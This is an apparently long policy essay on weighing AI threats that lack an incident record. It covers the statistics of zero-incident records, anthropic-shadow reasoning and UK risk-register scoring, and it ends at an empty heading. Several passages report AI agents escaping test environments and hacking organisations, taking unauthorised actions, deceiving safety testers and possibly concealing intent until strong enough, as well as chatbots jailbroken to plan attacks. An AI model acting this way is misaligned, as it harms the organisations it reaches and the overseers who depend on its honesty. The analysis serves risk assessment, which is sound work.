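# How governments should weigh AI threats that have no incident record

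## What it means for a threat to have no incident record

Governments write most safety rules after something has gone wrong. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and the regulator changes the maintenance schedule. Several of the harms that serious people expect from artificial intelligence (AI) have never occurred, so a minister has no incidents to learn from. The restrictions that would guard against them, such as a ban on releasing the most capable models, would cost companies a great deal of money and deny everyone else whatever good those models might do. The minister has to decide without an incident record whether to impose such restrictions, and doing nothing is also a decision.

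In February 2026 a British member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks, would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government kept all its listed risks under review, and that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure rather than a discrete emergency (exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By October the government had gone further. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it named loss of control as a risk that new cyber security law might have to cover, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control.

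A United Nations scientific panel warned in July that there was no guarantee against AI causing catastrophic harm, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). Taken literally, this is a weak claim, because there are many technologies for which nobody can give such a guarantee, and the lack of one doesn't help a minister judge how probable the harm is.

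### The basic terms

A hazard is a possible source of harm with no intent behind it, such as an icy front step. A threat comes from someone or something that acts to cause harm, such as a burglar trying door handles along a street. The difference matters because threats, unlike hazards, adapt to defences. A burglar who finds the door locked may try the window.

The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* draws roughly this line, with accidents and natural hazards on one side and malicious threats on the other. Intelligence agencies assessing a terrorist group mainly weigh its intent and capability, according to the European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (2024). An AI system that works toward a goal its operators never gave it fits this scheme badly. "Threat" is the better word for it because it acts toward an outcome and may find another route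 when someone blocks the first, though an official might reasonably file it under accidents because it need not have any malice.

An incident is an event in which the harm happened, such as when a visitor slips on a step and breaks a wrist. The incident record is the documented list of such events. A near miss is an event that could have led to the harm but did not, such as when the visitor slips but grabs the railing and stays upright.

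The standard definitions for AI come from *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The term includes near misses and deliberate misuse, so it is broader than "hazard" in the ordinary sense.

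Whether a threat has an incident record can depend on how broadly "indirectly" is read. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and one entry, *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), counts this use as an incident. The entry's explanation, written by an AI system, is that deadly attacks followed. On that reading, AI-assisted terrorism already has a record. Someone who wanted to know whether the chatbots made any difference to the attacks would be slower to add the entry.

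Tests fit none of these categories. Meyer reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (November 2026) that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators never meant to carry out the plans, so this was not a near miss. The exercise is evidence of the help an attacker could get from a chatbot, not evidence that an attacker has got it.

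Likelihood is the estimated chance that a defined event happens at least once in a stated period, such as a one in five chance that at least one visitor falls on a particular step before the end of February. "Somebody will probably fall" is not a likelihood because it gives neither a number nor a period. The number is useless without the period. If an event has a 1% chance each year and the years are independent, its chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%, over ten years and about 40% over fifty. Risk combines likelihood with severity. Perset and Aranda give the example of an explosion at a chemical plant, which is a greater risk if the plant is in a densely populated area.

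Confidence is how good the evidence behind the estimate is. Suppose the old owner of the house counted falls for twenty winters and puts the chance of a fall this winter at one in five. The new owner, who has never seen the step in winter, also guesses one in five. The likelihood is the same, but the old owner's estimate has much higher confidence.

People often mistake low confidence in an estimate for low likelihood. Low confidence means that new evidence could move the estimate a long way, up as easily as down. If the new owner has to decide tonight whether to grit the step, one in five is still the number to act on. The low confidence is a reason to look at the step first, if that is easy and the visitors have not yet arrived. Likewise, a minister with a poorly supported estimate has reason to gather better evidence and choose measures that are easy to revise, but no reason to treat the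 threat as impossible or certain.

### Three ways to lack a precedent

Whether a threat has an incident record depends on how narrowly someone defines the event. Pandemics have a long record, but there is no record of a pandemic that someone started on purpose with a chatbot's help. Any event becomes unprecedented if its definition includes enough conditions, and people on both sides of an argument about AI narrow or broaden the definition when it suits them. So it helps to ask what exactly is missing, and there are three quite different answers.

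In some cases the harm has never happened in any form. Before July 1945 nobody had set off a nuclear explosion, so there were no past cases to count. An estimate of such an event has to come from theory, tests of the parts, or analogy, and the main uncertainty is whether the mechanism works at all.

In other cases the harm has already happened without AI. Past incidents then help governments estimate how bad the harm is, how often people attempt it and what usually stops them, but not how much AI adds to the risk. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call this addition the marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what society already faces from earlier technology such as search engines. A long history without AI can worry people more because it proves that the harm is possible, but it can also reassure them if it shows that most people who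 tried it failed.

Other threats have had only smaller precursors. A forest, for example, may have had many brush fires but never burnt down. Governments can count the small fires, but it is hard to know whether what kept them small, such as a wet spring or a nearby fire station, would stop a big one.

A threat can have both a precedent by other means and precursors of its own, but each situation calls for different evidence. A minister who is told only that something "has never happened" does not know which kind to ask for.

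### Where the main AI threats stand in December 2026

| Threat | The event with no record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Autonomous AI systems escape human oversight and nobody can readily stop them | Only smaller precursors have happened |
| AI-assisted biological attack | An attacker kills large numbers of people with a pathogen or toxin that AI helped to make or spread | It has happened by other means |
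| Large-scale autonomous cyberattack | AI agents disrupt a country's essential services without people directing them | Only smaller precursors have happened, though comparable damage has happened by other means |
| Sabotage by an AI system | An AI system deliberately damages or subverts a system to which it has access | Only smaller precursors have happened |
| Sabotage by an AI supplier | A company uses its AI product to damage or subvert a customer's systems | It has happened by other means |

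Loss of control is the hardest to place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. That has never happened by any means, but in the summer of 2026 AI agents left their test environments and reached real organisations, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). It is reasonable either to treat those escapes as relevant to loss of control or to regard them as ordinary containment faults, which would leave it among the things that have never happened in any form. The experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025, before the escapes.

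People have carried out biological attacks without AI. Japanese army units spread plague in Chinese cities around 1940. In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella, a case that *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes. Terrorists have usually failed to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network wrote in 2024 that they had so far failed, which is slightly too strong because the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a nerve agent, and killed people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s involving ricin, a plant toxin. None caused mass casualties, mostly because the perpetrators made crude preparations of very low purity.

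In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat broke up a ricin plot. The doctor at its centre had used search engines and at least one AI chatbot to look into precursor chemicals and suppliers. Alexe reports that, according to investigators, he had not yet isolated any ricin. Terrorists also use chatbots for other things. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Antonia Jülich, who interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, found that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", though some of them said it had once considered mass-casualty weapons (The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes the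 findings).

The most detailed evidence on biology comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers, several with links to state programmes, used its Claude models for work that could serve medicine or weapons. One group planned to introduce mutations into bird flu that are associated with airborne spread between mammals. Anthropic estimated that Claude's help there was mainly clerical, and it does not consider the cases a sign that an attack is imminent. It chose the most notable cases it had found, so they do not show how common such work is. They came from actual use of the models, whereas earlier examples of AI misuse in biology had generally come from research settings, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

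Of these threats, cyberattack has moved furthest towards having an incident record. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues, following the first edition of the international report, classed the evidence for AI-enabled hacking as unclear but growing, as they did for biological attack and loss of control. The second edition, eight months later, lists cyber risks among those with robust empirical evidence. In most of the intrusions that Anthropic describes from December 2025 to August 2026, AI carried out or orchestrated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware each time security software detected it, until it was no longer detected. In another case, criminals took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

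There are already cases of autonomous AI in cyber operations, but not at large scale or without human direction. Malware has caused damage at large scale without AI. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017, spread by itself across the world and did billions of dollars of damage. A minister who calls this threat purely theoretical is relying on a view that is a year or two out of date.

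Whether sabotage has an incident record depends on who does it. Suppliers have subverted their customers' systems before. The Swiss firm Crypto AG, secretly owned by American and West German intelligence, sold governments rigged cipher machines for decades. There is no public case of an AI company doing anything similar through its models. The evidence on sabotage by AI systems themselves is thinner. A British safety evaluation found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online, and *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes deception as well. An agent that deceives its testers subverts the test, which is a minor form of sabotage, but far less serious than wrecking a power station. This placement deserves the least confidence of any in the table.

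### Speculative and unlikely are different things

A speculative threat is a harm that has not yet occurred but that people argue could occur, based on theory, tests or analogy. "Speculative" here describes the state of the evidence. In everyday speech it also suggests "far-fetched", which damages policy arguments by implying that the threat is unlikely when nobody has estimated its likelihood.

In June 1945, two possible harms from nuclear weapons were speculative in the strict sense that neither had an incident record. One was that an atomic bomb would destroy a city. The other, which some physicists had raised earlier in the war, was that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Theory made the first so probable that the United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design, and calculations had all but ruled out the second. Bommasani and colleagues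 argue that evidence for policy can include theoretical prediction, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm.

The physics of a bomb was far better understood than the behaviour of AI systems is now, so comparing the two makes predictions about AI seem more reliable than they are. Experts disagree more when theory is weak. Bommasani and colleagues found that some experts thought the risks of AI-enabled biological attack, hacking and loss of control were decades away, while others expected harm on the scale of whole societies within months. Such wide disagreement is a reason for low confidence in any single estimate, but not for lowering the estimate toward zero.

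### The two errors

A government that faces a speculative threat can err by restricting an activity to prevent a harm that would never have come, or by waiting for proof of a harm that does come. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this predicament, in which capabilities advance quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly, the "evidence dilemma". It includes entrenched, ineffective measures among the risks of acting too early, so a government can restrict an activity and still suffer the harm.

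A government that waits too long finds out, but one that restricts needlessly usually doesn't, because a decade without incidents looks the same whether the rule prevented the harm or the harm was never coming. The losses from a needless restriction are products that nobody built and research that nobody did. Officials therefore have a motive to restrict too much, since people know whom to blame for a disaster. There is also pressure against restriction, because the companies it would hurt know who they are and can lobby, while the future victims of a harm that hasn't happened cannot.

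Reversibility does not settle whether to act or wait either. Waiting looks like the worse mistake because nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, after its developer has published it, while a minister can lift a ban on releasing a model a year later. But a ban meant to last a year may prove nearly as hard to reverse once agencies have been set up and funded to enforce it and firms profit from it.

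## What the absence of incidents shows

The commonest argument against acting on a speculative threat is that it has not happened, so it is unlikely. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Nobody has recorded a case of the harm.
2. If there had been a case, somebody would have recorded it, so there has been none.
3. If the harm were likely, it would probably have happened by now.
4. The coming years will resemble the past ones.

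If all four steps hold, this is a good argument, and it is roughly how most people decide that a lift is safe. For AI, its strength depends on how long a period "by now" covers and on whether the past years are a fair sample of the coming ones.

### What four quiet years rule out

If a harm occurs at a steady average rate of r events a year, and one event doesn't change the chance of another, the chance of no events in T years is exp(−rT). This follows from dividing the T years into n short intervals, each with a chance rT/n of containing an event. The chance that none of them contains one is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rT) as the intervals get shorter. A higher rate therefore makes a long period without events less likely.

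To find the highest plausible incident rate after a period with no incidents, statisticians usually calculate the rate at which such a period would have had only a 5% chance. The chance of no incidents in T years at a rate of r per year is exp(−rT). Setting this to 0.05 gives rT = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so r is about 3/T. This is the 95% upper bound, and the approximation is called the rule of three. The rule also works for counted trials, where the bound on the chance per trial is about 3/n after n trials without an incident. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact figures: 29 clean trials bring the bound below one in ten, 299 below one in a hundred, and 2,995 below one in a thousand.

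Doctors have used the rule of three since the 1980s because a record with no adverse events is often too short to show that a treatment is safe. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new dye for X-ray imaging that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The old dye harmed about 15 patients in 10,000. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new dye, which could therefore be twelve times as dangerous as the old one and still have produced that clean record without great luck.

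Chatbots have been in wide use for four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. With T = 4, the 95% upper bound of 3/T is 0.75 events a year, which gives a 53% chance, 1 − exp(−0.75), of at least one event in any given year. Four years without an AI-assisted mass killing are therefore almost no reassurance, because they do not rule out, at 95% confidence, that one is more likely than not every year. For comparison, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, which puts the bound at about 3.7% a year.

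The figure of 0.75 is the top of a range, and using it as a best guess in a calculation can make a risk look larger or smaller than it is. For example, the newborn daughter of Smith, one of Winkler's co-authors, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Taking the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate looked cautious but understated the danger. It gave a 1.8% chance that she was ill, while Winkler and his co-authors' best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%.

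When there is no record of incidents, a best guess depends mostly on what people believed beforehand. Winkler and colleagues assumed that the new dye was probably about as safe as the old one. After 167 patients without an incident, they estimated the risk at 0.022%, far below the bound. A different starting assumption would have given a different estimate. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reports two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that it gets out, but they differed more than ten-million-fold.

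### Counting users or models instead of years

Four years sounds short, but the bound looks tiny when it is calculated per user-year instead of per calendar year. According to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its release, 1 billion by August 2026 and 1.2 billion by late September. Assuming steady growth between those figures, that makes roughly 2 billion user-years, which lowers the bound to 1.5 events per billion user-years.

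But with 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT, a bound of 1.5 events per billion user-years allows 1.8 events a year. That is looser than the bound of 0.75 a year from counting years, because most of the use is recent and the coming year will have more of it than an average past year did. Nearly all of those users also mean no harm, so counting them shows only that ordinary use rarely ends in disaster, which few people doubted.

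The risk of an attack is better measured per attempt. None of the 40-odd ricin cases caused mass casualties, which puts an upper bound of about 7.5% on the chance that an attempt does. But almost all of those plotters worked without a chatbot, and whether a chatbot raises the success rate is the question in dispute.

For loss of control, the natural unit may be the model, since the worry is that one model turns out to be dangerous. The research institute Epoch AI has listed 33 publicly disclosed models, most released by mid-2025, whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If none of the 33 caused the harm, the bound is about 9% per model. If the risk were that high, the next 30 models would bring a 94% chance of at least one disaster. Epoch AI projects about 30 models with ten times that much training computation by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

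### Where the steps can fail

**The coming years may not resemble the past ones.** According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), past statistics are valid only if the system has not changed. AI systems change every year. The calculation can allow for a changing rate, because the chance of seeing no incidents depends on the sum of the yearly rates. Four years without an incident therefore put an upper bound of 3 on that sum, but don't show how it divides between the years.

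| How the yearly rate has moved | Upper bound for next year | Chance of at least one event next year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steady for four years | 0.75 | 53% |
| Doubled every year | 3.2 | 96% |
| Halved every year | 0.1 | 10% |
| Zero for three years, then steady | 3 | 95% |

These patterns are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real one. Growing capabilities are a reason to expect something like the second row or the last, in which a recent model first made the harm possible. But developers also add safeguards, and defenders get AI too. Someone who thinks protection is improving faster than attack can reasonably find the same four years reassuring, though the absence of incidents is not enough to tell which view is right.

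**People may not notice or report incidents.** For any claim that a drug had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The calculations above account only for the number followed and the length of time. If only a share d of events is recorded, the upper bound rises from 3/T to 3/(dT). Four years without a recorded incident are then consistent with up to 1.5 events a year if half go unrecorded, and up to 7.5 if nine in ten do.

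*Missing data as data* uses burglary as an example. If 99% of a city's residents say they have not been burgled, burglary must be rare there, but if only 10% say so and the rest don't answer, it may not be. Registers that depend on voluntary reports are closer to the second case. The International Atomic Energy Agency's database of nuclear trafficking relies on what member states choose to report, and the National Academies call it incomplete. Drug regulators tell companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports by doctors and patients, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

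An empty incident record is much better evidence about mass poisoning than about sabotage by AI systems. People would notice a mass poisoning, and journalists would be eager to find out whether a chatbot had helped, although they might need the attacker's chat logs to do so. But if an AI agent weakened a piece of security software, the result could look like an ordinary bug, and the engineers who fixed it might never ask how it got there.

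**Trials may not be independent.** If a model has a dangerous flaw that appears only in unusual conditions, a billion people using it in ordinary conditions are in effect repeating the same trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar trials and ρ is how strongly results within a group are correlated. With groups of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, a thousand trials count as about 290 independent ones. However large a group is, it can never count as more than about 1/ρ trials. If ρ were only 0.01, a billion users of one model, treated as one group, would count as about a hundred. The formula is an approximation, as Kaur says, and nobody knows the right ρ for a catastrophe, but it is a good reason to distrust any argument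 that relies on the sheer number of users.

### How far silence should move an estimate

The rule of three takes no account of what anyone believed beforehand. Bayes' rule does, and in its simplest form it works with odds:

odds after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence if the threat is real ÷ chance of silence if it is not)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the evidence is under two views and does not estimate risk. If the absence of incidents was equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and nobody should change their mind. The absence counts against a threat only to the extent that it is less probable if the threat is real than if it is not.

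Sometimes the absence of incidents is much less probable on one view of a threat than on another. Bommasani and colleagues' June 2025 report describes some experts who expected society-wide harm within months and others who thought it decades away. Suppose "within months" meant a 90% chance by December 2026. No such harm has come, which had only a 10% chance on the first view but was nearly certain on the second. The ratio of these probabilities is about 0.1, so someone who gave the two views even odds in 2025 should now give the "within months" view about 9%. People who made confident short-term predictions should concede that the absence of harm counts against them.

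Suppose someone had said in late 2022 that there was a 2% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack with mass casualties. Four years without an attack had a 92% chance (0.98⁴) if that was right, and were certain if there was no threat at all. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would now give the 2% claim a 48% chance, which is hardly a change. It would take about 114 years without an attack to count as heavily against this claim as eighteen months counted against the confident one. Yet 2% a year adds up to a 45% chance of an attack over thirty years, and many governments would spend a good deal to avoid that.

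The same contrast appears in laboratory tests. Kaur compares two models, one of which gives harmful answers half as often as the other, and considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. If the worse model fails once in 100 prompts, this result divides the odds that the tested model is the worse one by about 14. If the worse model fails once in 1,000 prompts, the result lowers those odds by only 23%, which is very weak evidence. So the absence of incidents is least informative about rare catastrophes, the threats for which people most often cite it.

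### Harms that nobody would survive to record

Some harms would leave no one to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate the probability of such harms from history will underestimate it. ("Anthropic" here means "relating to human observers", not the company.) In their example, a disaster such as a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in some past period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it.

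If a disaster strikes 50 of 100 planets like this one and leaves survivors on only 5 of those 50, people remain on 55 planets. Only 5 of the 55, or one in eleven, have the disaster in their past. People who took one in eleven as the probability of the disaster would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, because the true probability is one in two. The factor grows without limit as survival becomes less likely, and for events that would certainly end humanity, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

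Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, answers that this leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors do tend to see fewer disasters than the true chance would produce, but their long survival is itself evidence that the true chance is low, and in his analysis the two effects cancel. Suppose a people has survived 22 generations and two eruptions, each of which had a 90% chance of killing everybody. They have seen one eruption per eleven generations. If the true chance of an eruption were 50% per generation, they would have had about a one in 500,000 chance of lasting that long. If it were one in eleven, they would have had about a 15% chance, so they should believe the rate they have seen.

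The case for the anthropic shadow gets much of its appeal from a comparison with fishing. A net with six-inch holes would catch no small fish whether or not the pond had any, so catching none is no evidence about them. Survival is different because it becomes less probable as the danger rises. Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars who is in no danger and could have seen life on Earth die out. He argues that she can take the record at face value, and that people on Earth have the same facts about eruptions as she does. The remaining dispute is whether they should reason differently because their own existence depended on the outcome. This involves unsettled questions about how to treat one's own existence as evidence, and Thomas expects people to contest his answer, but he has the stronger argument on the volcano example.

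No sensible AI policy depends on this disagreement. Most of the threats in question would leave plenty of witnesses, and Ćirković and colleagues were writing mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids. For threats of human extinction, four years without an incident provide no evidence about the risk if Ćirković and colleagues are right. If Thomas is right, those years count as much as they would for any other threat, which only puts an upper bound of 0.75 a year on the rate.

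### When people treat silence as a warning

Some people who fear a threat treat the absence of incidents as a sign of it, as American officials did in 1942 when they took the lack of sabotage on the west coast as a warning. The AI version of this argument is that a system clever enough to be dangerous would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, so one should expect good behaviour from a dangerous system.

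The absence of incidents can be evidence for a threat only if an incident would be evidence against it. In any period there is either an incident or none, so the two probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose the chance of no incident is 99% if the threat is real and 95% if it is not. The chance of an incident is then 1% if the threat is real and 5% if it is not, so an incident should divide the odds that the threat is real by five. Hardly anyone who treats the absence of incidents as a warning would accept that. If they would also count an incident as confirmation, then no incident record could change their minds, and their belief does not depend on the record.

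An absence of incidents is about as likely if an AI system is hiding something as it is if the system is harmless. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the absence neither supports nor refutes the suspicion that the system is hiding something. Anyone who holds that suspicion needs some other observation that is more probable if they are right, such as the system behaving worse when it has reason to think that nobody is watching. They should also say beforehand how many careful searches would have to find nothing before they became less sure.

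## How national risk registers score events that have never happened

For years the British government's National Risk Register has listed some events that have no incident record beside floods and rail accidents, with a likelihood and impact score for each so that planners can compare them. The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The current edition, published in July 2026, contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

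In the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), officials describe the register as a planning tool, not a prediction. A hospital planner who wants to know roughly how many beds a bad pandemic would fill can use a likelihood that is right to within a factor of five. A minister deciding whether to ban something needs a more precise estimate than the register was designed to give.

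### Getting onto the register

Every risk has an owner, usually the department that would have to deal with it, such as the health department for pandemics. The owner writes a scenario, estimates how likely and how bad it is, and defends the estimates to other experts.

Before that, the risk has to qualify. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published the rules from an earlier edition of the classified assessment, which require a credible possibility that the event will happen within two years. This generally means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the coming year. An attack can also qualify without a probability estimate if there is credible evidence that someone intends and is able to carry it out and that Britain is vulnerable to it.

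A 1 in 100,000 chance is a very low threshold, and few of the AI threats that worry serious people would fall below it. Producing evidence is harder, though the evidence needn't be an incident. Departments may propose a new risk because of fresh research, an exercise, an emergency abroad or a change in what an attacker can do. A cross-government steering group then asks whether the scenario has consequences that no other entry covers, whether it is much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and where it would fall on the register's grid of likelihood against impact.

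Risks that don't meet the criteria go onto a list for later review. A risk can be listed because officials have too little evidence to assess it, because its description is too specific to work with, or because it would do much the same damage as a more likely risk. A speculative AI threat could be listed for any of these reasons.

Leaving out a risk because it would cause the same damage as another makes sense if the aim is to respond well. If a runaway AI system knocked out the electricity grid, hospitals would need the same generators as they would after a storm, so planners would learn little from a second entry. The government deliberately plans for consequences that many risks share. But leaving the risk out works badly for prevention, because generators do nothing to stop an AI system from escaping.

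### The reasonable worst case

The owner of a risk describes it as a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of the risk once highly unlikely extremes are excluded. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that leaves people without electricity and other essential services for several weeks. That is far worse than an ordinary flood but much less severe than one that covers all of London.

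All owners write the same kind of scenario, because a list that compared one risk's best case with another's worst case would be useless. Under the rules the Inquiry published, the scenario must be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on suitable background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. River records show roughly how severe a plausible flood could be, but for an event that has never happened, the owner has to exclude the extreme versions without having seen any version, which is one reason the method has critics.

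The choice of scenario affects the score because the likelihood is for that scenario, not for the general kind of event. A pandemic that kills at least 10,000 people in Britain is more likely than one that kills at least 800,000, so an owner who writes a more severe scenario should get a lower likelihood.

An owner can also write the scenario too narrowly. Before 2023 the register's pandemic scenario assumed an illness like influenza. According to the 2025 edition, the reasoning was that a plan for influenza would largely work for other diseases spread by the respiratory route. After the coronavirus pandemic, the Cabinet Office widened the scenario in the 2023 edition to "known or unknown pathogens" and stopped assuming any particular route of transmission.

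### Likelihood and impact

Owners estimate the chance that their scenario will happen at least once within five years, or within two years for malicious risks, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. Officials turn the percentage into a score from 1 to 5.

| Score | Chance within the period | Matching phrase in intelligence reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Remote chance |
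| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely |
| 5 | Over 25% | Anything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |

For accidents and natural hazards, the owner works out the percentage from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, officials assess the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine the three into one percentage. They do this using a standard table that matches phrases such as "highly unlikely" to ranges of probability, so that analysts mean the same thing by the same words.

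The phrases are least helpful for events that have never happened. "Remote chance" covers everything from 0 to 5%, which includes the three lowest scores. An attack described as a remote chance could have a likelihood of 0.1% or 4%, a fortyfold difference, and most unprecedented attacks probably fall in that range. Someone has to choose between a 1, a 2 and a 3 on other grounds.

Risk owners score impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour (such as public outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials then combine the seven scores into one. For deaths, a score of 1 means between one and eight, and a score of 5 means more than 1,000. An attack that killed 1,100 people would therefore get the same score for deaths as a loss of control over AI that killed everybody. This does little harm in emergency planning,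 since a government that can cope with thousands of deaths is well prepared. But it is a serious problem if anyone uses the scores to weigh AI threats, because the people most worried about those threats mainly fear outcomes beyond the top of the scale.

Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the figures. The review groups named in the earlier classified edition covered subjects such as cyber security, natural hazards, economics and chemical and biological weapons, but not AI. Each score also gets a confidence rating, which depends on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that might change the assessment. The register shows uncertainty as lines extending from a risk's dot on the grid, which rightly keeps confidence separate from likelihood.

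### How "disease X" gets its score

"Disease X" is the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. The 2026 register scores it as catastrophic, with a 5–25% chance in five years. There are no data on such a pathogen, so the risk's owner has to build the scenario from assumptions.

The owner of the pandemic risk assumes that up to half the population falls ill. In the entry that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released from the classified assessment, 4% of people with symptoms need hospital care, 2.5% die, and nobody does anything to slow the disease. In a population of 67 million, that means up to 33.5 million people ill, 1.34 million in hospital and about 840,000 dead. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* gives the same totals for the 2025 register.

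The guide does not show how it reached 5–25%, but a simple count of past pandemics gives a figure within that range. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) reports four influenza pandemics in the past hundred years, and COVID-19 makes five. If pandemics arrive at a steady rate of five a century, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22%. A pandemic caused by a new pathogen would therefore be a harm that has already happened by other means.

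That count includes mild pandemics, however, such as the swine flu of 2009, which killed about 450 people in Britain. The scenario kills 1.25% of the population. Only one pandemic in about a century came anywhere near that, the 1918 flu, which historians estimate killed about 228,000 people in Britain, or roughly 0.5% of the population. One event per century gives a five-year chance of 4.9%, just inside the band below. A score of 4 is still defensible if modern travel has made severe pandemics more likely, or if officials mean the chance of a pandemic of roughly this kind. But someone who takes the register's definition of likelihood literally would have reason to think the score is a little high.

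UKHSA's assessment raises another doubt. It uses the same five bands and five-year period as the register, and it adapted its influenza scenario, in which half the population falls ill, from the register's pandemic entry. UKHSA put the chance of an influenza or novel coronavirus pandemic above 25%, according to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*. But a pandemic of either type cannot be more likely than an equally severe pandemic from any pathogen, which the Cabinet Office put at 5–25%. Either the scenarios differ in severity more than they seem to, or one of the two bodies has chosen the wrong band. The gap might be small, say 24% against 26%, but the register would score those estimates as 4 and 5.

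Other entries draw on incidents in other countries. Britain has never lost its whole electricity grid, so the 2026 edition uses the voltage surge that blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025. New analysis can also change a score without any new incident. In 2026, officials raised the impact score for losing drinking water to catastrophic after finding that it would affect essential services much more than they had expected.

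The register also covers a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain or its allies. No country has ever fired a nuclear weapon at another by mistake, so this entry has no precedent or close substitute for one. Its likelihood band was 5–25% on the 2025 grid and 1–5% on the 2026 grid. Officials evidently changed their judgement without any new incidents. The lack of an incident record therefore does not by itself keep a threat off the register.

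### Where the register puts AI

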